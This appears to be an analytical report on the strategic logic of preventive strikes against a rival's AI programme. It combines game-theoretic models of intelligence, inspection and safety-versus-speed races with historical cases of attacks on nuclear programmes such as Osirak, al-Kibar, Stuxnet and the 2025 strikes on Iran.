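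In the example from Jelnov and colleagues, 90 per cent of rivals are the kind that never opens up, and all rivals badly want a bomb. On a scale where losing its bomb to an attack is worth 0 and having a bomb and escaping attack is worth 1, a rival values having no bomb and being left in peace at only 0.15. The watcher is willing to strike when it thinks the chance that the rival has a bomb is at least about 53 per cent. The paper works out the results for a precision of 80 per cent, and the other two rows follow from its formulas.

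| Precision of intelligence | Chance that the rival builds a bomb | Chance of a strike after a report of "no bomb" | Overall chance of a strike | Chance of a strike on a rival without a bomb | Does a rival with low inspection costs open up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 73% | 78% | 28% | Yes |
| 80% | 74% | 37.5% | 73% | 8% | Yes |
| 90% | 11% | 0% | 18% | 8% | No |

When precision rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the rival becomes more likely to build a bomb, because the watcher puts more trust in reports of "no bomb" and an undetected bomb is therefore more likely to survive. The watcher still attacks after 37.5 per cent of these reports, including correct ones. Rivals build bombs so often at this level of precision that, even after one such report, the watcher puts the chance of a bomb at 53 per cent.

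The pattern reverses above a precision of about 86 per cent. (The article prints 82 per cent for this example, but its formula gives 86.) Most rivals no longer try to build, because the watcher would probably find out. Even after a report of a bomb, the watcher does not always strike, because bombs are now so rare that the report may well be wrong. Mistaken strikes remain about as likely as before, at 8 per cent, partly because rivals that would lose little from inspection stop opening up and rely on the watcher's intelligence to clear them.

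How abrupt the change is depends on the payoffs. If the rival would regret losing a bomb to a strike more than passing up the chance to have one, the watcher never strikes after a report of "no bomb", however precise its intelligence is. For all the payoffs that Jelnov and colleagues consider, the rival never does worse when the watcher's intelligence improves. They suggest that a rival might therefore gain by leaking information about itself, which could be less burdensome than admitting inspectors.

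That advice seems to contradict Bas and Coe, in whose model secrecy helps the rival, but the two rivals have different things to hide. Bas and Coe's rival is known to be working towards the weapon, and secrecy gives it time to finish. It may have to prove that its progress is slow to avert an imminent attack, but if progress is fast, it should hide this for as long as it can. As in Fearon's model, mere statements do not help in either case.

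A state may also want its rivals to think it is further ahead than it is. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model, in which a suspected bomb attracts an attack, with an earlier one by Baliga and Sjöström, in which the weapon deters some attackers who would otherwise strike. In the earlier model, a state that keeps its facilities closed can gain some of the protection of a bomb without building one. Whether a state would benefit from bluffing about AI would depend on what its rivals believed. An exaggerated claim might protect the state if they thought a finished system could retaliate, but it could provoke a strike if they thought the system was nearly finished and could still be destroyed. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds that a government without a bomb might refuse inspection because it wants to be attacked in order to win support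 at home and abroad.

### What changes when the programme is building AI

Some of this reasoning applies to AI with little change. A government that fears a rival's AI would still have to weigh its belief about the programme against the harm a strike would cause, and would have reason to wait while success looked distant. The uncertainty Debs and Monteiro describe about whether a programme exists also arises if a government can run a secret project alongside its country's commercial laboratories.

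The models of nuclear programmes, however, usually rely on a clear sign of success. Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when the rival acquires the bomb, so a watcher can learn from the absence of one. In a modified version of their two-stage example, a late-stage programme has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding each year. After five years without news, the watcher puts the probability that the programme is in its late stage at only 23 per cent. This estimate can never exceed 25 per cent, because a programme that had got so far would probably have succeeded already, and the watcher would know.

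AI has no agreed equivalent of a test explosion. If success left no visible sign, the watcher in this example would believe after five years that there was a 67 per cent chance the programme had at least reached the late stage. Most of that figure, 57 percentage points, is the chance that the rival has already succeeded. The watcher would therefore be more alarmed but less confident that a strike could still prevent anything.

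Nuclear models also treat success as a single event, whereas an AI programme may become more dangerous by degrees. Suppose the watcher's loss of 10 comes in ten equal steps, and a strike would undo only the latest step while causing the watcher a loss of 2. The watcher would never strike, even though it would eventually lose all 10. If a strike could end the whole programme, it would be worthwhile as long as more than two steps remained. The watcher would then do better to strike early than to wait for signs of imminent success, because it would lose 1 with each step it allowed. But slow change also gives the rival a chance to avert a strike by making yearly concessions, as in the bargaining model.

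Finally, all these models assume that the rival knows its own position, but an AI developer may train a system without knowing everything it can do, or how much further work would turn it into a military advantage. Such a developer cannot reveal the full truth even if it wants to. Suppose its tests are only as accurate as the intelligence service in the first example, recognising 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flagging 20 per cent of harmless ones. If the developer honestly announced a reassuring result and the watcher fully believed it was reporting truthfully, the watcher's estimate of the chance that the system was dangerous would fall only from 30 to about 10 per cent. That would be enough to prevent a strike that cost 2, but not sabotage that cost 0.5.

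## What can a state learn about a rival's AI, and does knowing more make the race safer?

A government considering a strike needs to know how advanced its rival's AI is. If the rival's own engineers cannot measure this exactly, an outsider will usually do worse. The government can watch from a distance, steal secrets or agree to mutual inspections, and each method reveals a different part of the rival's programme. In some kinds of race, more accurate information leads both sides to take greater risks.

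### What outsiders can see

Chips, buildings and power supplies are hard to hide. A foreign government can follow chip purchases, photograph data centres from space and estimate how much electricity they use. It can also read what developers publish. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps lists published evaluations, the scale of training and disclosures about models among the signs rivals could use to track progress. A government can use these signs to estimate roughly how large a system a developer could be training.

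Visible signs such as chip purchases reveal little about how good a rival's AI system is. Kreps points out that the important advances lie in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A laboratory that found a better training method could pull ahead without buying more chips. The purpose of a rival's work is just as hard to see, because the software that manages a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of armed drones.

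Published models can also be out of date. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, stress the gap between the systems companies have released and the more capable ones they may hold internally, citing a May 2026 report on AI agents at work inside companies by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, wrote that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. A shorter delay before release gives foreign governments more recent information, but it leaves everyone less time to discover what the model can do. Brundage adds that researchers struggle to understand how these systems work internally.

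Espionage could fill some of the gaps. Brundage thinks that the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events, and the organisers concluded that people who rely on public information probably have a flawed picture. How often players steal depends partly on the rules of the game, so this is weak evidence about real governments. A state that steals a model can run it as well as learn from it, and may catch up.

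### Why states would resist inspection

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, explain in the same collection why governments would find it hard to agree on inspections. They look at how easily an observer can tell a dual-use technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, an inspector cannot check compliance with an agreement from outside and has to examine the systems themselves. If the technology is also widely used, an inspector who gets inside will learn much that is unrelated to the agreement. When both conditions hold, a state has to choose between inspections too shallow to catch cheating and inspections that expose its economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of conditions the "dead zone" for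 arms control.

Limits on ships and aircraft are easier to verify without exposing other secrets, because their military versions are easy to recognise. The same is true of nuclear technology, because it occupies a small part of the economy and uses dedicated facilities. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit a power reactor, they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, and AI is used across the economy. Checking limits on a large general model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI", at least for such models.

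They propose instead to keep weapons that use AI recognisable as weapons. Governments have made weapons easier to tell apart from civilian technology before, though usually for other reasons. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, where an attack was less likely to destroy them, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. Unless governments make similar choices about AI, it is likely to make weapons harder to distinguish from civilian technology. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, armed forces quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and an uncrewed warship could look like a cargo vessel.

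A cartel of leading states and companies would set the rules. It might require military AI to carry a verifiable digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and reach decisions through steps a person can follow. Members would audit one another and refuse advanced military AI to countries that did not comply. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one state could enforce such rules alone, because American chip controls did not stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. They also think a pact between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many important states and firms. Companies might join to earn higher prices from governments, keep access to markets and get state help with compliance costs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their rules, likewise began out of concern for fair commercial competition and only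 later turned to proliferation.

A watermark identifies only the systems whose owners have declared them. Civilian AI would not need one, so a secret military system without a watermark would look civilian. Auditors would have to tell the two apart, which is the problem the cartel was supposed to avoid.

Vaynman and Volpe also argue that the temptation to cheat would be too great unless certain conditions hold. A member must not be able to keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it, and the first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its adversaries. A government that fears a decisive strategic advantage believes these conditions do not hold. The cartel might therefore prevent quarrels over drones and missiles, but it offers little to a state frightened enough to consider a preventive attack.

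### Checking the use of computing power

An agreement could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. Kreps suggests that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy-use patterns could let states show restraint without intrusive inspection. The table lists these methods alongside two that involve examining the AI systems themselves more closely.

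| Proposal | What it could reveal | What it would miss or expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking computing power (Kreps) | Whether a developer could carry out a very large training run | Misses better algorithms and the purpose of the run |
| Measuring energy use (Kreps) | Whether a data centre is running, and roughly how hard | Misses which model is running |
| Auditing hardware (Kreps) | Which chips a declared site contains | Misses undeclared sites; may expose a site's weak points |
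| Marks and separate hardware for military AI (Vaynman and Volpe) | Which declared systems are military | Misses undeclared systems |
| Evaluators inside laboratories (Fudenberg and Koh) | How far unreleased models have advanced | Exposes commercial secrets to the evaluators |

The least intrusive checks also reveal the least about capability. Meters and audits might confirm that no declared site had exceeded a limit on training, but a laboratory with better algorithms could respect the limit and still pull ahead. A government that knew exactly how many chips its rival was using might still be unable to tell whether the danger had passed its own threshold for a strike. A state that planned to threaten sabotage if its rival came too close would have the same difficulty.

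### A race in which safety costs speed

Even perfect inspection might not calm a race, because it could show two states that they are almost level. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this possibility as a race between two states to build a powerful and dangerous technology. In the model, the danger is an accident that harms both states, such as losing control of an AI system, and neither state can attack the other.

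Each state starts with a capability x, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. If m is 6, a state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time. In a fully decisive race, the better performer always wins.

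The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s, the winner's safety level. If it fails, both states suffer a disaster. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. The examples here set η at 0.9, so a state values its rival's success at only 0.1. It would therefore rather win with an 80 per cent risk of disaster than see its rival win with no risk.

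Suppose both capabilities are public and the race is fully decisive. The state that is behind will cut its safety to as little as a tenth of the leader's, because it prefers winning to losing at any level above that. The leader has to be fast enough to beat a rival that does this. If the leader's capability is greater by Δ, it can win with a safety level of at most Δ/0.9. With a gap of 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster, while a gap of 0.9 allows it to be completely safe.

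If each state knows only its own capability, x, it sets its safety in a fully decisive race at x/(1 + η), which is x/1.9 here. A leader with a capability of 1 therefore chooses a safety level of about 0.53 and runs a 47 per cent risk, whether its rival is level or far behind. Disclosing capabilities would reduce that risk if the rival's capability were below about 0.53 and increase it if the rival's capability were higher.

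Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that do not know even their own capability, perhaps because nobody can predict whether research will succeed. Such a state cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it, so it takes less risk. Averaged over all pairs of states with capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster in a fully decisive race is zero if capabilities are unknown, 30 per cent if they are private and 38 per cent if they are public. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the figures are 44, 65 and 63 per cent. Private capabilities are slightly riskier than public ones in this narrower range because even the stronger state is often weak, and a weak state that does not know its rival's position cuts its safety sharply.

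### When disclosure raises the risk

In an earlier model of a fully decisive race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that public information was more dangerous between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this can reverse when luck matters more. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information is safer than private information if m is below about 6 and riskier above that. The next table, calculated from their payoffs, shows how the risk under public information changes with the gap between the states.

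| Gap in capability | Risk of disaster, fully decisive race | Risk of disaster, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.09 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 15% |

When the outcome depends partly on luck, two evenly matched states gain less from cutting safety, so both keep more of it. If m is 2, they take no risk at all. But a state with a large lead is no longer certain to win, and its reckless rival sometimes wins instead.

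The race to build the atomic bomb suggests how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed that a bomb was within reach. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of American output by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this course, disclosure would do the most good early, while nobody knows which methods will work, and the most harm near the end.

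The other historical examples in Emery-Xu and colleagues are less convincing. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind and sped up its own programme. Both cases show that beliefs about a rival affect how fast a state works, but they do not show how much safety the United States gave up.

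The danger grows if the loser can also cause a disaster, as it might if both countries were testing hazardous systems. Each state then accepts the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In a fully decisive race between states that do not know their capabilities, with a maximum of 1.44, the risk is 20 per cent when only the winner's safety matters and 56 per cent when the safety of both counts equally. The risk also rises when the states are more hostile to each other or a government cares less about a disaster.

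In this model, a wide and visible gap makes an accident less likely, because the leader can be careful and still probably win. The weaker state still cuts corners on safety, but in a fully decisive race it is sure to lose and gets a payoff of only 0.1. If it could attack, knowing about the gap might lead it to strike before it lost the chance. Disclosure that reduces the risk of an accident may therefore raise the risk of a preventive war.

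### How hidden progress tempts states to cheat

The states in this model interact only once, when each chooses its level of safety. In a longer contest, disclosure also lets each side see whether the other is keeping to an agreed pace. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh asked when rivals would slow down voluntarily. They model two companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

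Each company can change its speed of development at any time, from a pause to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed, slower than full-speed development. There is no danger as long as the most advanced system stays within what is known to be safe. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits. A company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The companies can keep to the speed of safety research if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other exceed that speed.

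The threat to race in response is a weaker deterrent if progress stays hidden until a system is released. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's profits at a rate of 100 per cent a year, and a rival at full speed lowers them at 80 per cent. Safety research can keep up only if companies develop at half speed, the companies discount the future at 40 per cent a year, and unsafe systems cause a disaster at a rate of 20 per cent a year. If current profit is 1 a year, staying at half speed is worth 3.33 to each company. Racing is worth 2.5 if the rival responds at once, plus 1 for every year it goes undetected. A company therefore gains by racing if its rival takes more than ten months to notice.

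Faster detection helps only in a middle range of danger. In this example, the companies could not sustain the safe pace if the disaster rate were below 10 per cent a year, however quickly they saw each other's progress, and could sustain it above 50 per cent, however long the lag. Between those rates, evaluators working inside the laboratories could make restraint possible by reporting progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh assume, however, that a system creates no danger before its release. If unreleased systems can also cause a disaster, a long lag adds a risk that their calculation does not include.

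They also assume that both sides agree on the limit of what is safe and that neither can mistake honest work for cheating. Governments looking at ambiguous evidence from each other's laboratories could not be sure of either, and a false alarm could end the agreement permanently.

### Two models in which preemption means racing

Other recent work on the race uses "preemption" without meaning an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses it to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a situation in which the only stable outcome is for both states to race.

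The two papers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe can stop the race. Suppose that racing brings a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe with cost C, and that a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. A state that is sure to win by racing against a paused rival gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average, which is worse than a safe defeat if C is above about 5.7. If the rival is racing and would cause the same risk anyway, the state loses 0.15C on average whether or not it races, so C doesn't affect its decision.

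Tan studies a race of the second kind, already under way, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy despite a negative expected value. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, a pause makes a safe outcome more likely, so a bad enough catastrophe can make a mutual pause stable. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether one state's restraint reduces the total danger.

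Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. Tan argues that verification would slow the race during development but destabilize its last stage, when a state might break the agreement and deploy its AI. Sharing the winner's gains with the loser could reduce the temptation to do so.

### Is long ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

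Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period if governments could follow its progress. Once AGI existed, it might help leaders foresee how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a mobilisation.

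Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Competition rewards companies for neglecting safety and security, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if others do. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Rapid progress would leave that state little time to check whether it was right.

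Kreps and Brundage start from different forecasts. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right about the pace, there is no long period of ambiguity to shorten. The early Cold War does not settle the matter, because those years combined secrecy with very rapid changes in weapons.

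Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives some support to Brundage. In it, a fast race with clear information is most dangerous when the competitors are close, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to remain near parity. Kreps could answer that the model measures the risk of accidents, whereas she is worried about a war caused by one side misreading the other. Her argument is strongest for that kind of war, since a government that can see its rival is years from a breakthrough has less reason to attack.

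But speed alone does not produce that knowledge. Kreps argues for acceleration only if it comes with "structured transparency", and she concedes that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stayed closed. Governments would need time to negotiate the audits and disclosures she has in mind, and a faster race would leave them less time to do so.

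## When have states attacked a rival's nuclear programme, and did it work?

Nuclear programmes provide the longest record of governments deciding whether to attack a technology that a rival is still developing. Since 1941 states have bombed, raided and sabotaged such programmes, mostly during wars that had begun for other reasons. They have also planned many attacks that they never carried out.

### Who attacks, and whom

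Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. This was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were opposed. The estimated effect of earlier conflict is nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Other researchers reran the analysis on the original data in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show why earlier conflict and attacks are linked. Past conflict may make leaders more afraid of a rival's bomb, as Fuhrmann and Kreps argue, or the same disputes may cause both the conflict and the attacks.

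Fuhrmann and Kreps counted sixteen attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports that only two came in peacetime, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Some of the wartime attacks had little to do with stopping a bomb. Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, for example, were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

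Fuhrmann also describes at least ten pairs of states in which one side considered an attack but held back. In 1967 Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility, at Dimona. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike in the 1980s on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

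Fuhrmann and Kreps use statistical evidence to challenge the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Individual cases look different, however. Indian officials worried about condemnation, and the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Both findings could be true. A state that fears a rival's bomb often has reason to fear its army too, so it may be hard to separate statistically the motive for attacking from the reason for holding back.

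The two peacetime attacks each delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany's nuclear programme needed. Hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water to Germany. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States did not attack some Iraqi facilities because it did not know they existed.

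The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb. But Bas and Coe found that governments tend to wait until a programme looks close to success. By then, it may have many sites. In the earlier example of a state that would lose 10 if its rival succeeded and 2 by striking, an early strike with a 90 per cent chance of working is worthwhile once the state thinks its rival is 22 per cent likely to succeed if left alone. Waiting brings better evidence and makes a strike easier to defend in law, but if it cuts the strike's chance of working to 30 per cent, the state needs to be 67 per cent sure that its rival would succeed.

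### Attacks that Washington considered and rejected

After 1945 some Americans wanted to destroy the Soviet atomic programme before it ended the American monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 for destroying any unallied country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. An attack also did not seem urgent. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. President Truman's advisers formally rejected preventive war in 1950, though Fuhrmann notes that some of the American elite still called for strikes during that decade.

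The United States came closer to attacking China. According to the National Security Archive (2001), President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending in covert paramilitary teams, and American officials discussed military action with Taiwan. Under President Johnson, the military studied options that included using nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. American officials also sounded out the Soviet government about working together, but it was not interested.

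American analysts did not know enough about the target, China's nuclear programme. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24*, from 1963, records much new evidence, mainly photographs, but gaps so large that the analysts could not judge how far the programme had got. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. The device it tested in October 1964 used enriched uranium, so destroying the reactor they suspected of making plutonium would not have prevented the test.

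US officials also came to doubt that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much. A State Department study of October 1963 recognised the bomb's direct military value to China as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory, according to a later National Security Archive collection. A second study, in 1964, concluded that the danger did not justify an attack with serious political consequences or high military risks. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) follows the debate through the Kennedy and Johnson presidencies.

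North Korea was a different problem in 1994 because the United States knew where the main plutonium facilities were and expected that it could destroy them. The crisis began when inspectors found irregularities at North Korean plants and the government announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said of the nuclear programme that his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The risk was enormous because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. An attack might also have come too late to eliminate plutonium that North Korea had already separated.

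The Agreed Framework ended the crisis. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, a longer pause than most attacks have achieved, though neither side kept the bargain in the end. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006. This outcome is close to what the bargaining models predict when a strike is possible but would bring very heavy losses.

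### Osirak and the argument over acceleration

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, but it did not retaliate for the raid. By then it was fighting Iran and had little capacity to open another front.

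Israel knew where Iraq's reactor was, but the reactor's purpose was less clear. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and international inspectors monitored it. If Iraq had diverted material to make a bomb, it would probably have lost its supply of French fuel.

Iraq's nuclear programme expanded after the raid on Osirak. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes an estimate by the political scientist Dan Reiter that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures alone do not show that the raid caused the growth, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade and had other reasons to want a bomb.

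Iraqi sources provide better evidence. Braut-Hegghammer uses them in *Revisiting Osirak* to argue that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but within ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a preventive attack can raise the long-term risk that the target will acquire the bomb.

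Whether an attack brings a bomb closer depends on how much work it destroys and how much the target increases its effort in response. Suppose a programme needs ten more years at its present level of effort. An attack destroys five years' work, and the government doubles its effort in response. The remaining 15 years' work takes seven and a half years, so the bomb arrives two and a half years earlier than it would have without the attack. If the attack destroyed 12 years' work instead, the bomb would arrive one year later than it would have without the attack. An attack may also lead a government that had no weapons programme to start one.

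Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq never got the bomb. Amos Yadlin, a former Israeli military intelligence chief who flew on the mission, wrote that after Israel's attacks the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this deeply misleading at best, because it omits what Iraq did in the 1980s. A better defence is that the raid deprived Iraq of its supplier. France refused to help the programme afterwards, as Fuhrmann and Kreps point out, and Iraq had to develop ways of enriching uranium instead.

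On that view, Israel gained time, and Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the war that followed, rather than the raid, interrupted the secret programme. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, he might have had a bomb in the 1990s that he would not have sought without the raid. The evidence on his intentions supports Braut-Hegghammer's account, but nobody can know how long he would have been content with a monitored reactor.

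### A reactor in Syria and a worm in Iran

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building housed a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find the plants needed to turn plutonium into a bomb. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he believed that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback".

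Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it had started operating. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel's silence about the attack may have made retaliation less likely, since it let Syria's leaders avoid admitting what they had lost. Few governments condemned the raid. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, which makes this the clearest success on record. But civil war broke out in 2011 and the government lost control of the area, so the raid alone does not explain the lack of rebuilding since then.

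Sabotage can delay a programme without an open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges in Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz while showing normal readings to the operators. Designing it required detailed knowledge of the plant's control equipment. Around the beginning of 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges, and many analysts think the worm had damaged them.

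Estimates of how long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years. The low estimates are based on measured output at Natanz, which produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The high estimates came from American officials, who compared Iran's progress with what it might have achieved without the worm. Outsiders cannot check that comparison. Iran repaired the damage, went on adding centrifuges and did not retaliate with force. The worm also spread to computers outside Iran, where security firms found and analysed it, so its makers could not expect to use the same method again.

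### Iraq in 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 had several aims, but the public case for it rested largely on weapons that Iraq did not have. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. United Nations inspectors returned the following month and found no evidence of a revived programme before the war began. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons for the United States and its allies, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

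The earlier attacks may have contributed to the mistaken belief, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had forbidden weapons. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq expanded a secret programme whose extent Western governments discovered only after the Gulf War. That discovery made analysts less willing to take a lack of evidence as reassurance. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have forbidden weapons. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state sometimes attacks an unarmed rival because waiting for proof seems too dangerous. The model describes the 2003 invasion better than careless intelligence alone does, but the United States was not in a close race and would have risked little by giving the inspectors a few more months.

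### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the press suggested. Neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran, its facilities were widely spread and perhaps partly secret, and its own experts could rebuild what it lost. But Iran and Israel fired directly at each other in 2024, so the first reason no longer held when the attack came in 2025. The attack went against their forecast but fit their finding that violent conflict usually comes first.

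Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. On 22 June the United States bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, notes in *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* that Iran retaliated on a large scale, whereas Iraq and Syria had not retaliated after Israel's earlier raids. Iran's targets included the Israeli nuclear research centre at Dimona, but the BESA Center says the retaliation achieved little.

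Officials immediately disagreed about the damage. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, the CIA's director said rebuilding the main facilities would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Some of the disagreement came from measuring different things. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant might take years, but a state that still had its enriched uranium and a small hidden set of centrifuges could make material for a bomb much sooner.

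The main uncertainty is Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it to weapons grade, around 90 per cent. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country has checked the stockpile since. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* stresses that the 440.9-kilogram figure is therefore an estimate from June 2025, not a measurement of the current stockpile.

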